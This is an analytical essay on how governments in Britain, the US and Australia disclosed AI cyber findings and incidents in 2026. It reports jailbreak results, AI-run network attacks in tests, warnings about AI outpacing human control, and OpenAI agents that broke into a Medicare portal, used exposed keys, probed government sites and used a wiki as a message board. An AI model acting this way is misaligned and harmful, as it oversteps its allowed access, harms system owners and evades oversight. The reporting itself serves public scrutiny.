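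AISI also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened this estimate to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over two years, the tasks would become eight times as long at the earlier rate and almost 28 times as long if their length doubled every five months. Nobody knows whether either trend will last, but outsiders can compare such forecasts with later results.

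In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of vetted customers because it thought the model too dangerous to release widely. AISI tested the model and published its findings within days. In the hardest test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Mythos completed every step in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. AISI also warned that the network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

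This was close to the imagined hospital case discussed earlier, and AISI handled it well. AISI named the model, reported the failures as well as the successes, and explained how the test differed from reality, without publishing instructions for an attack. Naming the model was safe because few people had access to it and Anthropic had already announced what it could do.

Ministers then used the finding to warn business leaders. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister, told them in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that serious cyber attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but that AI models were becoming able to do such work. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the head of the NCSC wrote separately to the *Financial Times* to urge organisations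 to improve their basic security.

The ministers wanted company boards to take responsibility for cyber security, and Cyber Exchange's *AI cyber threats* (2026) lists a government code of practice for large firms and simpler NCSC help for small ones. They also encouraged businesses to join the NCSC's Early Warning service, according to the law firm Wiggin. That request was probably the most useful part of the letter because it gave people who accepted the warning one easy thing to do, like the order form in the radon experiment. Firms that joined might also find out whether their own networks were vulnerable, which they could not learn from the letter.

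### What American agencies publish

US intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessments have treated AI mainly as something rival countries will use. In March 2025, for example, the agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They gave little evidence for this and did not ask the public to do anything. Congress, which requires the assessment, can question the agencies about it in public and then in private. Because they focus on foreign rivals, the assessments leave out many of the dangers that American models pose to Americans.

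CAISI, the US testing body, has sometimes published much more detail. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. Anyone could download the DeepSeek model and repeat such a test. But the result suited a government that wanted people to buy American AI, and outsiders could not tell whether CAISI would have published an equally embarrassing result about an American company.

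International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that by June 2026 the US body that vets new models had been told to stop publishing its reports. If so, Americans lost their best official source of evidence about frontier models. A small budget may also limit what the body can publish. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts that budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, and gives the body's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

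American officials have been most open when they wanted people to fix something. On 21 October 2026, the FBI, the NSA and CISA urged organisations to fix two flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. The agencies advised anyone who could not install the fixes to disconnect the affected systems until they could, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Engineers could examine the flaws themselves, so they did not have to rely on the agencies' assessment of the danger.

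That month President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Task Force. In November, Clayton said on television that the PHP flaws were a "legacy vulnerability" and that this kind of discovery and repair "goes on all the time". Two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, sounded more worried when they told him, in a letter of 17 November published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), that AI was finding and exploiting flaws faster than many organisations could respond.

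The senators also pointed to AI agents that had entered bank customers' accounts without authorisation, a series of attacks in Japan, and a Chinese model that tried to contact a server in China during a test. They acknowledged that the model's attempt did not show malicious intent. They credited much of this information to CNN, American banks and researchers at the company Cohere, and cited no findings from the task force.

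In their letter, the senators asked the task force for a plan that would assign responsibilities to agencies, set measurable goals and fix dangerous flaws faster. They wanted the benefits to reach hospitals and small businesses as well as large technology companies. They did not ask for a public assessment of the threat, so the task force could do everything they requested and still leave a hospital manager unsure how likely an attack was.

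### A senator's account of Mythos

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." International Business Times UK noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed this.

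The quotation left out what kind of event it was, so many readers could reasonably have thought that an AI model had escaped or that a foreign government had used it to steal from the NSA. Nearly two weeks later, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reported a US official's explanation that Mythos had found the weaknesses during a red-team test, in which an organisation has its own people attack its systems so that it can repair them.

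It was also unclear what "almost all" referred to. International Business Times UK referred both to almost all US classified systems and to nearly every system the NSA had tested the model against. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, said the systems belonged to the NSA and Cyber Command. If testers chose ten old systems and Mythos broke into nine, for example, "almost all" would be accurate for the test but badly misleading about the government as a whole.

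Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* journalist who had reported the remark, later warned against taking it literally. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* quotes him as saying that the result surely depended on "using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". He regretted leaving out such caveats. The NSA had still not said what it found.

The result is hard to interpret without the missing test conditions. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so an attacker would first need a way in. If the testers gave Mythos an ordinary employee's account, the result would mainly show what a disloyal employee could do with the model. It would be far more alarming if Mythos started outside the network and needed no human help. The public also did not learn whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses.

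The NSA had good reason not to name the systems, and perhaps to say nothing until it had repaired them. But protecting informants was not a strong reason for silence, because the NSA had tested its own networks with a company's product. Once the remark was public, the agency could have confirmed that it had run a test, described in general terms what access the model started with, and explained what "almost all" meant. Instead, the public had to rely on a senator's memory of a conversation, a journalist's second thoughts and an unnamed official.

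Warner's remark probably also did little to help people demand the records, since it was not an official acknowledgement by the NSA. Voters learned from it that their government took Mythos seriously enough to test it on secret networks, but a hospital or bank could not use it to judge its own risk.

### The June restrictions

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

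The best public account of the order is a letter that Warner and four other Democratic senators sent to the administration on 4 August, included in full in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". Paganini had reported on 22 June that a jailbreak prompted the order. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after negotiating with Anthropic out of public view for eighteen days, it lifted the remaining restrictions.

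A jailbreak does not fully explain the order, because it works for Americans as well as foreigners. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told International Business Times UK that hackers were already buying American identities to reach restricted models. The department may have barred foreigners because export law was the fastest power it had. It may also have had a reason that it kept secret. The published explanations do not show that the NSA's test caused the order, though the timing encouraged people to connect the order with Warner's remark.

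The order also excluded AISI, the foreign body best placed to give the public a second opinion. International Business Times UK reported that allied governments had no warning, though they kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview. Users learned of a problem when the service stopped, but the government did not tell them whether their past use had put them at risk or what would make the models safe again.

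The unexplained order did not keep markets calm, though officials sometimes stay silent to avoid alarming investors. According to the senators, the share price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. The senators had a political interest in criticising the administration, and the share price may have risen for other reasons. Their main complaint is still hard to answer, because companies could not know what would trigger the next order. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

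The senators accepted that the government might have faced a real danger and might need to keep some details secret. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, explaining how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable weakness or a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. The request resembles Thompson's condition that governments may keep secrets if the rules about those secrets are public. Publishing such rules would not have revealed how the jailbreak worked.

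### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is about a different danger, that AI may soon do much of the work of building its successors. The institute's directors wrote the four-page letter, which the institute sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026 and published on its website the next day.

The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on information from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). At Anthropic, AI did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of the company's research work. Anthropic had not yet recorded AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

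The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from about half a workday's worth at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding their shares in the company.

AISI's directors were concerned that even partial automation of AI development could produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems missed could affect the next generation of models. The directors considered this a more immediate concern than recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, and they did not claim that this would necessarily happen. They also pointed out that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months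 before releasing them, so governments may learn what the models can do only after a long delay.

The Straits Times quotes the directors' judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. In a passage that Burnham read to MPs, and that LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes, the directors said they believed AI could outpace human control on its current course, but that they "remain highly uncertain". They thought progress could accelerate as early as 2027. Shortages of computing power or training data might instead slow it, as might AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

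The figures show that AI companies are using AI much more, but not that their research is advancing at the same rate. Six days of an agent's work may include five days of failed experiments. The companies also produced many of the figures themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had used its own models to rate how much of the work AI was doing. The evidence justifies inspecting the companies' internal research, but it is too weak to predict when people might lose control of AI.

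Burnham, like Sunak, said he did not want to be alarmist. He told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. LBC and other outlets reported the comparison without the underlying numbers. His statement would be true whether reports rose from ten in six months to eleven in one month, or from a thousand to five thousand. Reports may also have risen because organisations became more likely to suspect AI. The government could easily have published the number of reports and explained what counted as AI-assisted.

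| Statement | What outsiders could check | Request to readers |
|---|---|---|
| British intelligence paper, 2023 | Little beyond whether the forecasts came true | None |
| NCSC forecast, 2025 | Predictions with defined probabilities | Update systems and follow guidance |
| Ministers' letter, April 2026 | AISI's results for a named model | Make boards responsible and join Early Warning |
| Warner's remark, June 2026 | Almost nothing | None |
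| PHP warning, October 2026 | The flaws and their repairs | Repair or disconnect systems |
| AISI letter, November 2026 | Some published company figures | None for households |

The most useful warnings were about faults that someone could fix. AISI's letter may describe a greater danger, but it was useful mainly to governments, legislators, developers and voters, for whom its admission of uncertainty mattered as much as its warning.

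### Whether agencies know more than they say

Warner's remark supports the suspicion that agencies have alarming information they do not publish. He learned of the NSA's test only because the agency's director told him, and the public learned of it only because he repeated part of the conversation. There may be other tests that no legislator has mentioned.

Legislators' public remarks after private briefings are a poor guide to what the briefings contained. A senator who hears something frightening has more reason to speak than one who hears that a test found little. If ten committees were briefed and only one was alarmed, the public might hear only from that committee's members. Secrecy rules also encourage vague remarks, since expressing general alarm is easier to defend than disclosing an exact finding.

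Legislators do not always get prompt briefings either. On 7 September 2026, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July.

People inside AI companies have often made more frightening claims than officials. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI's directors worried about a related danger but seem not to have estimated its probability. Clayton was milder still, calling the PHP repairs routine, though he was talking about software flaws rather than human extinction.

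Officials may be withholding information, but they may also know less than the companies do. AISI's letter relied heavily on company figures for its account of automated research. The *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI, prompting a question to Burnham in the Commons. If AISI cannot test a model, it has no test results to conceal, and its caution may reflect a lack of knowledge.

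The companies' warnings may not be more accurate, since talk of dangerous powers can make a product sound impressive. Some companies have nevertheless accepted setbacks that an advertiser would avoid. WSOC-TV reported that on the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing the company's latest model, to improve its safety. The delay makes it more likely that he believes his warnings, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

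Both suspicions could be correct about different subjects. The NSA knows far more than Anthropic about weaknesses in classified networks and what foreign governments intend, but far less about how Anthropic's unreleased models behave. People therefore cannot rely on either alone to judge how worried to be. Agencies could help by publishing how many models they have tested, how many serious findings they have withheld and which models they have been unable to examine. This information would reveal few secrets and would show whether an agency was silent because it was withholding findings or because it lacked access.

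### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposes an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its four principles are that people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that governments and the public should learn about its risks, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

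The Prime Minister's Office worded the second principle as "governments and the public are told about the risks", and added that developers should share their knowledge and report incidents promptly. The wording does not specify who must tell the public, but in LBC's summary the task falls to developers. If Burnham means this, a company that concealed a dangerous result would break the compact, but an intelligence agency that did the same might not. To cover agencies, the compact would have to require governments to publish their own findings too, or explain to an independent reviewer why they should not.

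AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Inc. Russia describes the standards as voluntary. The Prime Minister's Office promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Amodei welcomed Burnham's proposal and said that human control "needs real mechanisms behind it", according to Vanguard (2026). Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Britain could pass such a law without other countries' agreement, but some developers might withhold their products from Britain.

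The compact will be hard to agree on, because the G20 normally works by consensus and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The leaders are not due to meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, those tasks will be about five times as long by then.

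## How quickly governments disclosed AI incidents

People notice within hours when an attack shuts down a public service, but an AI agent that reads a few files on a little-used website may go unnoticed. The public will hear about it only if a company or an official decides to disclose it.

The table covers five incidents that became public between July and November 2026. The delay is the time from each event to its first public account, whoever gave it.

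| Incident | When it happened | When the government knew | When the public heard | Who told the public first | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 98, of which 14 came after OpenAI told the government |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Not known | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3 after the attack ended |
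| OpenAI agents on US government websites | Summer, exact dates not known | Not known | By 25 September | OpenAI | Not known |
| Outage of the NSA's internal network | By 17 November, start not known | Not known | 17 November | CNN, from unnamed sources | Not known |
| Attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | Disruption on 27 November, start of the break-in not known | By 27 November | 27 November for the disruption, 30 November for the use of AI | The department, then the Prime Minister | 0 for the disruption, 3 for the use of AI |

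The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The NSA outage is in the table because officials traced it to fixes for flaws that AI had helped find. Nobody has shown that an AI system attacked the network.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and researchers use its statistics portal to look up total spending on treatments and medicines. In June, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. OpenAI intended the agent to use published figures.

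Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Most accounts give the date as 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California.

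The agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Australia's security agencies did not detect the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs, but the company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person on 1 September, and critics faulted the company for not raising the incident at that meeting, according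 to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which draws on Guardian Australia.

OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and it used an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister in charge, later admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

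### Fourteen days in Canberra

Staff found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday they began checking whether the flaw was real, and the head of cyber security alerted other executives. Staff confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Information Age found that the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

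Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later from New York. SBS News published *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) early on 24 September, Sydney time, so Albanese's office had known about the breach for about five days before the public did.

Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), which apparently misdates the breach to 18 July. This is a good reason to withhold details but a weaker reason to say nothing. By 15 September, officials had confirmed the flaw and could have said that an AI agent seemed to have used it and that they were still finding out what it had read.

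Officials also had a security reason to wait. Staff were repairing the portal from 14 September, and naming it earlier could have led attackers to a server that anyone could control without a password. The government later closed the portal and moved its data to a safer system. But the portal was a statistics website, and officials could have closed it in an afternoon with little disruption to anyone except researchers.

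The emails and text messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. That worry may have hurried the government's announcement, in which case the public learned of the breach when it did partly because OpenAI could have announced it first.

The timing of the disclosure also raised questions, because Albanese was at the UN to argue for international control of AI, and the breach supported his case. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that Jane Hume, the opposition's deputy leader, said little when asked about the timing. The briefing on 22 September provides a more ordinary explanation for the date, but a political one is still possible.

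A fortnight was quick by Australian standards. Auditors found that Services Australia had processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. In an earlier case, a contractor for a New South Wales authority uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT, exposing up to 3,000 people's data. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* notes that the authority disclosed this more than six months later, on a public holiday. The authority said it had needed to check more than 12,000 rows. Those delays were arguably worse than the Medicare delay, because the people affected could have watched for fraud had they been told sooner.

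### Corrections and papers

The first official account of the Medicare breach was too reassuring. Albanese said the agent might also have interacted with three other websites, and Marles said this contact appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. Another model had sent specially written queries to a New South Wales service that records bushfires, and worked out database details its owners had not meant to reveal.

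Marles was relying on what investigators knew at the time, which was mostly what OpenAI had told them. A faster announcement would probably have contained more mistakes. Officials can reduce the harm from such mistakes by saying which facts are provisional and correcting errors as prominently as they announced the original information.

Much of the rest became public through Parliament. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. When an MP asked whether AI had written the notification email, Kwon said he did not think so but promised to check. A source then told Guardian Australia that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed and sent the email.

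On 23 November Gallagher released almost 100 pages of correspondence at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Without those papers, outsiders would know that the government had waited two weeks, but very little about what it did in that time.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's rapid review but did not release the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents that cause cyber incidents. Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify the government. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report promptly could expect some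 protection from penalties, but the time limit was still unclear.

Such a rule would address the longer delay. The public waited 98 days to learn of the break-in, and OpenAI's silence and Australia's failure to detect it account for 84 of them. The third recommendation does not set a deadline for ministers to tell the public, which took the other 14 days.

### Agents on US government websites

Within about a day of Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites. An Associated Press report from late September said these episodes happened in the summer. FBC News named the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and also mentioned university sites.

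Much less is known about these cases than about the Australian one. The accounts do not give the day of each visit, or establish when OpenAI told the agencies or whether the agencies had already noticed. The Associated Press wrote that the agents "probed" the sites, while FBC News wrote that they had "infiltrated" them. Testing a website for weaknesses without finding any is different from getting in, and an official statement could have clarified which happened.

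Albanese said agents had wrongly gained access to information in dozens of other cases, which he had not known about when he announced the Medicare breach. FBC News called the information "classified", which is probably too strong, since the Medicare files were not state secrets. Albanese's remark suggests either that American agencies did not yet know what had happened on their own websites, or that nobody had told the leader of a Five Eyes country, even while he was dealing with the same company over the same behaviour.

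### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The British government spoke about the attack on its welfare ministry much sooner, but claimants could already see that some online services were not working. On Friday 27 November, the day the department announced the disruption, a spokesman for Andy Burnham said the government had not ruled out "malicious" activity. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, described an unauthorised attempt to access the department's systems. Yeni Şafak reports that on Monday Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated the attackers had used AI tools.

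Speed is only moderate evidence that AI was involved, because criminals have used automated hacking programs for decades. Records of a model planning a step, reading the result and changing its approach would be much stronger evidence. Burnham may have seen such records, since the word "nature" could cover them, but he did not describe any. It is also unclear when officials first suspected AI, so the three days in the table may include time spent investigating as well as deciding what to say.

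Burnham told MPs that personal data had been protected. The department was more careful, saying that there was currently no evidence of data loss and that investigators were still checking whether anyone had looked at or removed information. According to IBTimes UK, it also told claimants that regular payments would continue and that it would not sanction people who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack. Researchers who study warnings recommend this kind of practical advice, and it did not depend on who the attackers were.

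Like Albanese, Burnham disclosed an incident while campaigning for international rules on AI, in his case the Manchester Compact. Both leaders had something to gain from these disclosures. This does not make Burnham's account of the attack wrong, but it means neither case shows how quickly a government would disclose an AI incident that undermined its policy, such as the failure of a system it had bought against its own testers' advice.

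Burnham ordered an expert-led review and said that other parts of government would receive its lessons. He did not promise to publish it.

### Counting AI-assisted attacks

Burnham said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and the NCSC itself described a marked rise since September. Press accounts included no figures for either statement.

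The NCSC's November guidance comes closest to a definition. It describes "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan an attack and adapt its next attempt to the results. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving these frameworks, and some had lost services or had systems compromised. But the guidance describes only one type of AI-assisted attack and does not establish which incidents the NCSC counts. The total might also include incidents in which a criminal used a chatbot to write a convincing email, or in which the victim merely suspected that AI was involved.

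According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A victim may therefore see a faster version of a familiar break-in and have to guess whether a model was involved.

Publicity can change those guesses. Suppose 200 organisations report attacks every month and ten of them suspect AI. If news coverage then leads 60 of the 200 to suspect it, the count rises sixfold even though the attackers have changed nothing. The NCSC could guard against this by publishing separate figures for attacks where its staff found evidence of AI and attacks where only the victim suspected it. Until it does, its finding about old weaknesses is more useful than the count, because it shows that ordinary repairs still work.

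### The November outages

Repairs also caused disruption that month. In a letter dated 17 November and published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senators Cantwell and Rounds told Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that governments and companies had shut down websites to repair October's PHP flaws, which the senators described as decades old. They warned that installing fixes across connected systems could take weeks or months and might disrupt essential services. CNN reported the same day that the NSA's internal network had gone down.

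That outage was the latest of several. They are listed here with the causes that officials and companies gave, mostly as reported in IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and related services | A software defect linked to an earlier network upgrade |
| 13 November | US air traffic communications and radar feeds | Heavy data traffic that overwhelmed old equipment |
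| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting the bank's own hardware |
| 17 November | The NSA's internal network | Repairs to PHP, after which some systems did not restart |

The air traffic failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stoppage. Other banks reported delays in transactions with Chase. United Airlines had a separate failure that lasted about half an hour.

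CNN's first report on the outage cited six unnamed people, who said that NSANet, which NSA staff use to share classified information, was down and that there was no evidence so far of a cyber attack. IBTimes Australia's *NSA's Highly Classified Internal Network Goes Down* repeated their account before the agency had confirmed anything. The Straits Times' *Classified US national security communications network hit by outage* reported that the NSA then acknowledged a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance and said that its most important capabilities were fully operational.

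Clayton soon gave a more specific official explanation, telling Fox Business that the NSA had been repairing the PHP flaws and that some systems had failed to "come back up" as expected. According to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment website relaying CNN's reporting, staff at the agency's headquarters first had to stagger their arrivals, then heard that they could return to normal, and by Tuesday night learned that the site would close to most employees until further notice.

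These statements are compatible, because a failed repair is still maintenance. But the NSA gave no indication that a repair had failed, and "temporary" was hard to reconcile with an indefinite closure. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or how severe it was.

Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, made the firmest denial. On Monday he said that the failures were "individually unrelated" and that the country was secure. On Tuesday he expressed "complete certainty" that the United States was not under attack, and blamed new technology running on very old computers. He may not have been talking about the NSA. CNN's sources said only that they had no evidence of an attack, and the NSA was still working out what had happened. Investigators can seldom rule out an intruder within hours, because skilled intruders hide their traces.

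Some people on social media doubted that so many failures in six days could be unrelated. The coincidence is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, since large computer systems fail often and journalists report minor failures more readily after a major one. People had better reason to doubt the NSA, because the public first heard of the outage from a leak, the agency's explanation was vague, and a minister had expressed more certainty than the evidence available that day justified.

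Clayton's account is probably right, judging by the public evidence. A source independently told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials had taken the network offline to install an update. The senators had described the same risk without mentioning the NSA. Clayton's account also included an embarrassing admission that the agency responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks had trouble repairing its own. Nothing public suggests that he was using this admission to hide a larger failure.

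The NSA had a fair reason not to announce the outage while it was happening, because a hostile government could have exploited the confusion. After CNN published, that reason still justified withholding the technical details, but not the basic cause. If the agency had said at once that a PHP repair had gone wrong, it would have warned hospitals and banks making the same repair to test it first.

### Incidents missing from the table

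These five cases are too few and too unusual to show how quickly governments normally disclose AI incidents. The differences in delay may reflect how visible each incident was more than how open each government is. Officials could not have hidden the disruption of British welfare services, and thousands of NSA employees knew about their network. The Medicare breach, which was invisible from outside, had the longest delay in the table.

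The dates also make recent disclosures look faster than they may be, because a table compiled in December 2026 can include a November incident only if someone disclosed it within a few weeks. If someone had secretly broken into another British ministry on 27 November and disclosure took 98 days, as it did in Australia's Medicare case, the public would not learn of it until 5 March 2027. The difference between Britain's three days and Australia's 98 therefore does not show that governments have improved.

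Other incidents may never become public. Albanese referred to "dozens" of cases, far more than the table lists. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported that agents had used the site as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour, along with six reports, but did not mention the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting outsiders go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". This can protect a victim that is still making repairs, as Services Australia was, but the cases of most interest to the public may then appear last.

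Even this small record shows that a government can check a company's report, fix the flaw and tell the public within two weeks. Governments can also miss an AI agent that has been inside their own websites and depend on the agent's developer to find out.

To measure how often governments stay silent, researchers would need a list of incidents that was compiled whether or not the public knew about them. California's yearly summaries of companies' incident reports, due from 2027, could supply part of that list. If a summary counted 30 incidents and journalists could identify only 12, the public would know that it had not heard about the other 18. However, the entries will be anonymised, which might make it difficult to match them to known incidents.
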